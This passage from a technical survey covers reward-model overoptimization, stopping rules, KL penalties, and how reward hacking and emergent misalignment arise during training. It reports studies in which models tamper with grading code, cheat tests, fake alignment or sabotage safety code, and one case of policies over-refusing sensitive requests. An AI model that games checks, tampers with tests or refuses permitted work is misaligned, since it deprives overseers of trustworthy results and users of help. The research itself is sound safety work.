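Stopping at half the best length loses about 15% of the best gain, and running for twice the best length loses about 39%. For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a run $x$ times the best length keeps a share $x(1 - \log x)$ of the best gain, which reaches zero when $x$ is about 2.7. A developer who knows the peak only to within a factor of two should therefore lean towards the shorter run. If the uncertainty is instead a fixed number of steps, the developer should lean towards the longer run, because stopping 112 steps too soon loses 15% here and stopping 112 steps too late loses 11%.

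How much quality is lost by training too long also depends on which equation is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning law fits DPO's win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fits them about equally well. With a quadratic, stopping at half the best length would lose 25% of the gain, and training for twice the best length would lose all of it.

A developer also can't easily predict the peak from the early part of a run. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from step 224 to step 516 and raises the best gold reward from 1.8 to 3.1. Yet at step 56 the two curves differ by only about 1%, far less than the noise in most evaluations. Because the formula for $d^*$ contains an exponential, a small difference in the reward model's robustness produces a large difference in the best training length.

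Replacing the reward model during training should restart the curve. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this at regular intervals, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances $d$ add up. Splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, though each stage would still have its own peak. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern with reward models that predict a single score. Updating them brought them back into line with the expert model, but the policy overoptimized each updated version within 200 steps.

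### When the peak came in other runs

The rise and fall also occurs with today's language-model judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to satisfy written lists of criteria, with a cheap model checking each criterion. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

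These step counts resemble the illustrative peak only by coincidence, since the projects used different learning rates and numbers of responses per step. The curve matters more in practice, because it can reverse a comparison between reward models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using judges of the same size that reason before choosing between two stories. They rated the policies with a 32-billion-parameter model. With a judge trained for the task, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge, the policy's rating peaked lower but was 542 at step 460. A developer who compared only the final policies would have concluded that training the judge made the policy worse.

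Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons wasn't a reliable guide to which judge was better either. At every size Raychev and colleagues tried, the reasoning judges agreed with the large model more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

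Experiments with human preference data are rarer. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* split its human comparisons into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. A policy optimized against one model got similar scores from both at first, but later the other model scored it lower than the first did. Lambert places the divergence at about 150,000 training samples. The two halves can share flaws, so this check probably detects overoptimization late.

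Performance on different goals can also peak at different times in the same run. At an earlier stage of that project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The Anthropic researchers concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while underoptimizing for helpfulness. Refusing scores well on harmful requests and is quicker to learn than answering helpfully. No single stopping point would have suited both goals, and they partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

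### Policy size matters less than expected

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's flaws sooner or needed a shorter run. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and had less to gain. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy also moved less per step, so it would need more steps to reach that divergence. As Gao and colleagues note, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

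In *Rubric Dropout*, the fall from each policy's peak to its average over steps 400 to 600 is a better measure of overoptimization than the gap between the cheap and the strong judge. On medical questions, that gap was larger for smaller policies late in training, averaging 40 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47 for a 4-billion one and 50 for a 1.7-billion one. This doesn't necessarily mean that smaller policies exploit the reward more. Yang and colleagues caution against interpreting the gap's size because it includes any constant tendency of the cheap judge to overrate weaker answers.

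| Policy size | Fall on medical questions | Fall on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.0 points | 17.1 points |
| 4 billion | 4.7 points | 21.6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 3.5 points | 15.9 points |

The fall in true quality shows no consistent trend with size. It depends far more on the subject, and each subject had its own criteria and test.

### Is a KL penalty the same as stopping early?

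Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A strong penalty made this divergence level off, so the gold reward settled at the value an unpenalized run had at the same divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

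*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that stopping at a chosen divergence is an implicit form of KL regularization. If early stopping and a KL penalty were exactly equivalent, developers could choose whichever was more convenient. A penalized run can safely continue once it has levelled off, while an unpenalized run must be stopped on time. Under a penalty, a rule that stops at a target divergence could trigger too early. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the divergence of a standard run first overshot and then shrank as training converged.

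Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later work suggests the opposite. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach that divergence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used early stopping in all of the chat experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and still found an advantage for the penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

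| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping alone | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison favours the penalty somewhat, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for its best strength, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting. The algorithms may also explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO already discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent version, so even their unpenalized runs were restrained. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that restraint, and an explicit penalty may have more effect when nothing else restrains the policy.

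Another of their experiments shows that gold reward depends on the path a policy takes during training as well as on its divergence. They kept the penalty but regularly replaced its reference policy with the current one. In theory, $i$ rounds of this lead to the same best policy as a single run with the penalty divided by $i$. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty gave, and its win rate on summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% under a fixed penalty.

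### Why divergence does not compare methods

Equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization when the methods differ. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 10 responses produces a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the starting policy, and picking the best of 1,000 produces 5.9. Each tenfold increase in $n$, the number of responses, adds about 2.3 nats because the method searches among responses the starting policy already produces. In PPO, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows with the square of the step count. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. A limit of 6 nats is generous for best-of-n sampling but may end a PPO run long before the gold reward peaks.

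PPO and best-of-n sampling look more alike when the amount of optimization is measured by proxy reward. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

Some of the divergence may also be unrelated to reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that neither model scores. Conversely, a small divergence can accompany a large change in the proxy reward. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of gibberish a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence is only 0.15 nats. If the reward model overrates the gibberish by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10, even though 1 response in 100 is now useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that KL regularization does not protect against such heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls slowly as their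 size increases.

How far the policy can safely move from its starting point also depends on which responses the reward model's training data covers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold reward under a KL penalty rose only while the policy stayed near its starting point, and fell at larger divergences. A method that instead modelled which responses the reward model could score reliably avoided this decline.

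### How much optimization can a dataset support?

More preference data should allow a longer run, because it makes the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they could not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the achievable gain grows as

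$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the gain in true quality. Extra optimization stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, and extra data stops helping if the policy isn't allowed to move far enough to use it.

Their model treats alignment as a problem of selection. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant, and the starting policy chooses among these without knowing their rewards. For any policy that learns from the comparisons, the expected gain $\Delta$ satisfies

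$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ comes from a standard inequality that limits how far a change of distribution can shift an average. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed. A policy within $K$ nats of it can raise the average reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise notes that the improvement in true reward is at most of order $\sqrt{K}$.

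The part with $M$ comes from counting responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even given the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. The expected value of that maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$ above the average. It grows slowly with $M$ because normal distributions have thin tails.

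Neither half of the argument depends on how the reward model is trained or which algorithm optimizes the policy. Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly attainable. A dataset that compares every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives their full ranking. For large budgets, a policy that uses this ranking comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. The same law holds when label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

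### What the law implies for run length

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$. If $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in the unpenalized PPO runs, the best number of steps grows as $\sqrt{\log(pM)}$. The table uses $p = 0.01$.

| Comparisons | KL budget at the bound (nats) | Limit on the gain | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ | 1.0 |
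| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 1.8 |

A thousand times as much data justifies only 1.8 times as many steps. Once the dataset is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats to the budget, whatever $p$ is. In the earlier kernel regression example, by contrast, eight times as much data allowed four times as much total training. Extra examples allow a much larger increase in training when a model learns from them directly than when a policy optimizes a reward learned from them.

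The absolute numbers in the table are not targets for a PPO run, because nobody has measured $p$ for a real dataset and PPO uses much more divergence than an ideal policy would for the same gain. At most, a developer can use the law to rescale a stopping point they have already found. If the reward model's data grow tenfold, the next run should be somewhat longer, but far less than ten times as long.

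### The experimental fit

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled responses to 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to enlarge the training set. For evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, increased $n$ in best-of-n sampling, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

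The following fits are for ten of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, trained on different amounts of data. An $R^2$ of 1 means the curve passes through every point.

| Peak gold reward grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the larger proxies. For the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and when labels were noisy enough to flip a third of the comparisons, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For setting a run length, the choice between the two forms matters less than the slow growth they share.

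A more important problem here is that dataset size is confounded with the number of reward model updates. Each proxy trained for one pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset gave the reward model a single update and the largest gave it 500. Some of the improvement attributed to data may therefore come from longer training. Gao and colleagues ran a control experiment in which four epochs on the same comparisons did no better than one. This makes longer training less likely to explain the whole curve, but the experiment used other models and batch sizes.

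The fits also describe the height of the peak, not its position. They show that the best achievable gold reward grows slowly with $M$, which supports the data half of the law. A stopping rule depends on where the peak occurs, and the fits don't directly test whether that is at a divergence proportional to $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. As an idealized substitute, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to favor those with higher proxy rewards. The results were close to those of best-of-n sampling, but unlike reinforcement learning, reweighting can never produce a response that the starting policy did not generate.

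### A plateau is different from a decline

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the formula levels off, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn downwards. The formula is only an upper bound on the gain, so a policy that gets steadily worse also satisfies it. If quality levelled off, training too long would only waste computing time, but in the illustrative example it eventually erased the whole gain.

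The two accounts differ in how the reward model scores responses for which it has little evidence. In the constructions that attain the bound, the proxy reward of each response is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its expected gold reward, so raising one raises the other. A response with little evidence gets a score close to the average, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward it.

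Ordinary reward models are not conservative in this way. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, one lucky win gave a poor response the highest learned reward, whereas its expected reward would have risen only modestly. Optimization shifts the policy toward responses that the proxy overrates, and the more the policy concentrates on them, the further the gold reward falls.

An imperfect proxy can produce other curves too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount causes no decline, since it still ranks them correctly. It also cites an analysis of inference-time methods in which true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer can't tell from a rising proxy reward alone which of these curves a run is following.

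## When does reward hacking take over a reinforcement learning run?

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. A policy trained against a learned reward model usually gets worse gradually, as it drifts towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. The decline can be more abrupt when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as unit tests that compare a program's output with the right answer. If the check is all-or-nothing, a response that exploits a flaw earns as much as a correct solution, so training makes such responses more common even if the policy at first produces one only once in thousands of attempts.

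Automatic checks test only the model's result, not how the model reached it, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. However, Mroueh (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that people think these checks are less prone to hacking than reward models trained on preferences.

### How a rare exploit grows

Suppose a policy has only two behaviours, an honest attempt that always fails and an exploit that always passes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses an idealized algorithm in which each step multiplies a behaviour's probability by an exponential of its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. With two behaviours, the average cancels and the odds of the exploit follow

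$$\text{odds}_{t+1} = \text{odds}_t \times e^{\eta\,(r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}})}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rewards stay the same, so the factor is constant. Let it be 1.2, and let the exploit start at 1 response in 10,000.

| Step | Share of responses that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 60 | 85% |

The exploit's odds grow by the same factor at every step, but almost nothing seems to happen for 30 steps, and then the exploit takes over in the next 30. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes over only about 13 steps later. If honest attempts passed half the time, the factor would fall to 1.095 and the takeover would take twice as long.

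In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company Prime Intellect tested this with a harmless flaw. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using one particular word. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the average factor by which the odds grew at each step.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it | Growth in odds per step |
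|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1.25 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.26 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 1.13 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 1.14 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 1.07 |

The two most common words fit the constant-factor model well. The rarer words grew more slowly on average, probably because many early batches contained no story with the word, which left nothing to reinforce. The starting rates of the rare words are also uncertain. All the percentages are consistent with samples of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" had appeared only once at the start. Still, "Tuesday" reached 47.7% by step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly but are not safe.

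How soon a run first samples an exploit depends on luck. If 1 response in 10,000 uses the exploit and each step samples 256 responses, 10% of runs will have sampled it by step 5, 50% by step 28, and 90% by about step 90. With 1,024 responses per step, those figures drop to steps 2, 7 and 23. Reward hacking can therefore begin at very different times in two runs with identical settings.

### Exploits spread when honest answers fail

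Most experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Mroueh showed that if a share $p$ of the responses passes, each passing response gets the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

In a group of 16 responses, an exploit that is the only response to pass gets a weight of 3.9. If eight correct solutions also pass, its weight is 0.88. The exploit therefore gets over four times as much reinforcement on a prompt that the model can't solve.

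Mroueh also derived the exact optimum of GRPO's objective with a KL penalty at each round. This optimum multiplies the probabilities of all passing responses to a prompt by the same factor, so exploits keep the same share of them. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and exploits the check 0.01% of the time, exploits would make up only 0.05% of the passing responses even after long training. If the model never solves the problem, exploits would make up all of the passing responses. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so an exploit reinforced on hard problems can spread to easier ones.

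Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found direct evidence that scarce reward for honest solutions drives hacking. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems and gave the models access to the grading code, without suggesting that they use it. The hacking went through the same three phases across five random seeds for each model.

| Approximate steps | What happened |
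|---|---|
| 0–10 | Many responses tampered with the grading, but most of these attempts failed |
| 10–25 | Tampering declined and honest attempts increased, though few succeeded |
| 25 onwards | Tampering returned in a form that worked, and came to dominate |

On easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering. The other model, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner tampering returned. By the end of training on the original problems, the first model tampered in 99.9% of responses when it had access to the grading code. Without that access, it solved 1.2% of test problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without access.

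Prime Intellect saw a related pattern when it combined the hidden bonus with writing instructions. The planted word took over after 38 steps when the model had to follow every instruction to earn any of the legitimate reward, and after 77 when it could improve gradually on seven of them. When the instructions were so easy that the model had nothing left to gain from them, the word took over after 47 to 51 steps. There is only one step count for each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

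A checker's accuracy before training can overstate how accurate it will be during training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a sharp threshold for checkers with fixed error rates. Training improves the policy if the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, and ruins it if the reverse is true. When exploits are rare, almost any checker meets that condition on average, but its error rate rises as the policy produces more of the responses that fool it. Rejecting correct answers is less dangerous than passing wrong ones. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a model can learn to avoid the kinds of correct answer that a checker rejects and still improve at the task.

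### Predicting when hacking starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. They recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in two environments, each with a known loophole.

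A model's rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset of hacking during training. Some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach the halfway mark. In one environment, the shortcut that eventually dominated was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the weaker check.

Sampling more responses per prompt tended to make hacking start earlier, as expected from the waiting times above. Training on easy prompts first, a common way to help a model learn, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

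Their simulator, SimHack, forecasts the onset without training the target model. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each simulated step it draws responses from these probabilities, scores them much as GRPO would, and adjusts the log-odds of a correct solution and of a hack, both relative to the third outcome. Let $\Delta_t$ be how far one of these log-odds has moved since the start. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

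$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t\,\big(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t\big)$$

The factor $\rho_t$ follows the learning-rate schedule. The term $b_t$ is a push from the responses just sampled, including responses to other prompts, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the change so far. If $A_t$ is zero and the push is constant, the odds grow by the same factor at every step, as in the two-behaviour example. The simulator learns from real runs how strongly results on each prompt affect the others.

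Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model. For comparison, they split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used one half to predict the other.

| Forecast based on | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

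A rank correlation of 1 would mean the recipes were in exactly the right order. One recipe has an error of zero in both rows, probably because its runs never reached the onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack's advantage over real runs partly reflects how erratic those runs are. For one recipe, the two halves disagreed by 45% on average.

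They also used the simulator to choose among orders of the same training prompts. In real runs, hacking took over 96.6% later on average with the four orders they selected than with four standard ones. Models trained on the selected orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking took over. The standard orders included easy-first, which tends to hasten hacking, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

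SimHack needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts, with every hack labelled. It can therefore forecast the spread of only those exploits that developers already know how to detect.

### From one task to others

A model's earlier training affects whether it hacks at all. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could either solve the problem or tamper with the test files. A separate, exact check measured true success. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack.

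Khalifa and colleagues then gave the other models SFT on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them without being asked to. The models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but two later reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero throughout. In another experiment, which kept the size of the SFT dataset fixed, a larger share of cheating examples generally made hacking start earlier. Removing the cheating examples before SFT kept one of the worst-affected models near zero for the whole run.

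The type of model matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack in its coding environment unless they were explicitly asked to look for exploits. Deng and colleagues saw Qwen3 models hack without being asked, so a model family that seems resistant in one environment may not be in another.

Hacking learned on the puzzle also carried over to ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues took solutions that passed the tests the model could see in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and had another model judge which ones cheated.

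| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models cheated differently on HumanEval than on the puzzle, which suggests that they had learned a general tendency to cheat rather than one trick.

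In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious kind of transfer in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to hack coding tasks in Anthropic's training environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Khalifa and colleagues list pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code among the results. The harmful behaviour followed from reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, without the narrow harmful examples used in supervised experiments on emergent misalignment.

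In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They found that the models learned to hack fairly consistently, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst-affected models gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time on three other tests. The researchers suggest that their small set of exploits was easy to memorize, and that more varied ones might change a model's behaviour more widely.

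Most of those evaluations used a single checkpoint, taken just after hacking peaked, so they can't show when misalignment appears. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested successive checkpoints. They questioned each checkpoint about a fixed set of hacked solutions and scored whether the model recognized that the solution was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. This score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Both measures rose during training, which may explain much of the correlation, but the score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did.

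### Why a fixed step count is a weak guard

True performance can peak well before hacking becomes common, so even a perfect forecast of the onset would not give the best stopping point. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on flawed tests and checked its programs against complete tests. They counted hacking as sustained once at least 25% of responses were hacks in two consecutive evaluations.

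| Approximate step | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 | The pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 49% |
| 124 | The score from questioning the model passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins |
| End of training | The pass rate is 86% on the flawed tests and 12% on the complete ones |

Between the peak and the onset, more and more programs passed the flawed tests while meeting only part of the full requirements. Stopping at step 164 would have been too late to keep the best policy. The 0.35 threshold is only descriptive, so its 40-step warning may not carry over to other runs.

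A step count copied from an earlier run is unreliable even if the recipe hasn't changed, because the onset of reward hacking varies between runs. By the median onset, reward hacking has taken over half of the runs. A developer who wants most runs to be safe has to stop much earlier, which cuts many good runs short. Changing the number of responses per prompt, the learning rate or the order of the prompts also shifts the onset.

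A low hacking rate at one checkpoint doesn't rule out a later takeover either. In the runs by Wu and Tang, tampering was declining at step 20, shortly before it took over. In some of the long runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. In the two-behaviour example, an exploit used in 5% of responses at one checkpoint reaches 67% only 20 steps later.

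Training with a correct reward may suppress hacking without removing what the model has learned. Beigi and colleagues switched from a flawed reward to a correct one at step 180, when 40% of responses hacked, and the rate fell to 3%. They restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A checkpoint that has stopped hacking can therefore be trained safely with the flawed reward for far fewer steps than the original model, even if the two hack equally rarely at the start.

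## Does emergent misalignment appear after the task has been learned?

Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, as a flawed reward can. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow Finetuning Can Produce Broadly Misaligned LLMs* (2025) by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave some alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*,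 gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

If a model learns the narrow task first and becomes broadly misaligned only later, a developer can keep the skill without the misalignment by stopping training in between. In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein argued in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this is usually possible.

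### The order of learning in code models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code. They trained a control version of each on secure code. For the open-weight models, each run was one epoch over 5,400 examples (about 40 steps at a batch size of 128), and they saved a checkpoint every few steps.

They measured broad misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). A model counted as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version.

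GPT-4o reproduced the original effect. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, which differed only in random seed. Three others became misaligned in one run. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure control, then measured how much of the final insecure-coding skill the model already had at that checkpoint.

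| Last safe step | Model and seed | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Misalignment appeared after most of the task had been learned, but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, passed its last safe checkpoint a fifth of the way through the epoch, after about 1,000 examples.

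Truthfulness followed a similar pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them an earlier checkpoint avoided the fall while keeping at least 90% of the task. Stopping early did not help in the other two, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 5.9% of the task at its last truthful checkpoint and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it. In the DeepSeek run, untruthfulness and insecure coding grew together, with a correlation of 0.89.

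OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not pick an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4o. Instead, they trained it again at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Measured by the sum of the learning rates, this run was 3% as long as the original, which suggests that the default settings trained GPT-4o far beyond what the task needed. But the smaller steps may have helped too, since Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate causes less drift even at the same loss. One run at one learning rate can't separate the effect of shorter training from that of smaller steps, and it doesn't show whether the model learned the task before it became misaligned.

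### Bad advice spreads sooner than bad code

Early stopping worked much less well in Schreiber and Goldstein's second experiment. They trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint. The other 11 had made an average of 38.6% of their total progress by their last safe checkpoint, and none had reached 90%.

The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93% for code. For code, Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by how often the model wrote insecure programs, but for medical advice they used the training loss. A skill can stop improving while the loss is still falling. The step counts are a fairer comparison, and they still differ widely. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 in the medical runs, and between steps 8 and 36 in the code runs.

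Part of the difference also comes from the test. Several of its eight categories concern harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice has already learned something close to what the test measures. Truthfulness is less closely related to giving dangerous advice, and it declined later. It fell in seven of the medical models, and four of those had a truthful checkpoint that had made at least 90% of the progress in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report four out of six because they exclude the model that had no truthful checkpoint.

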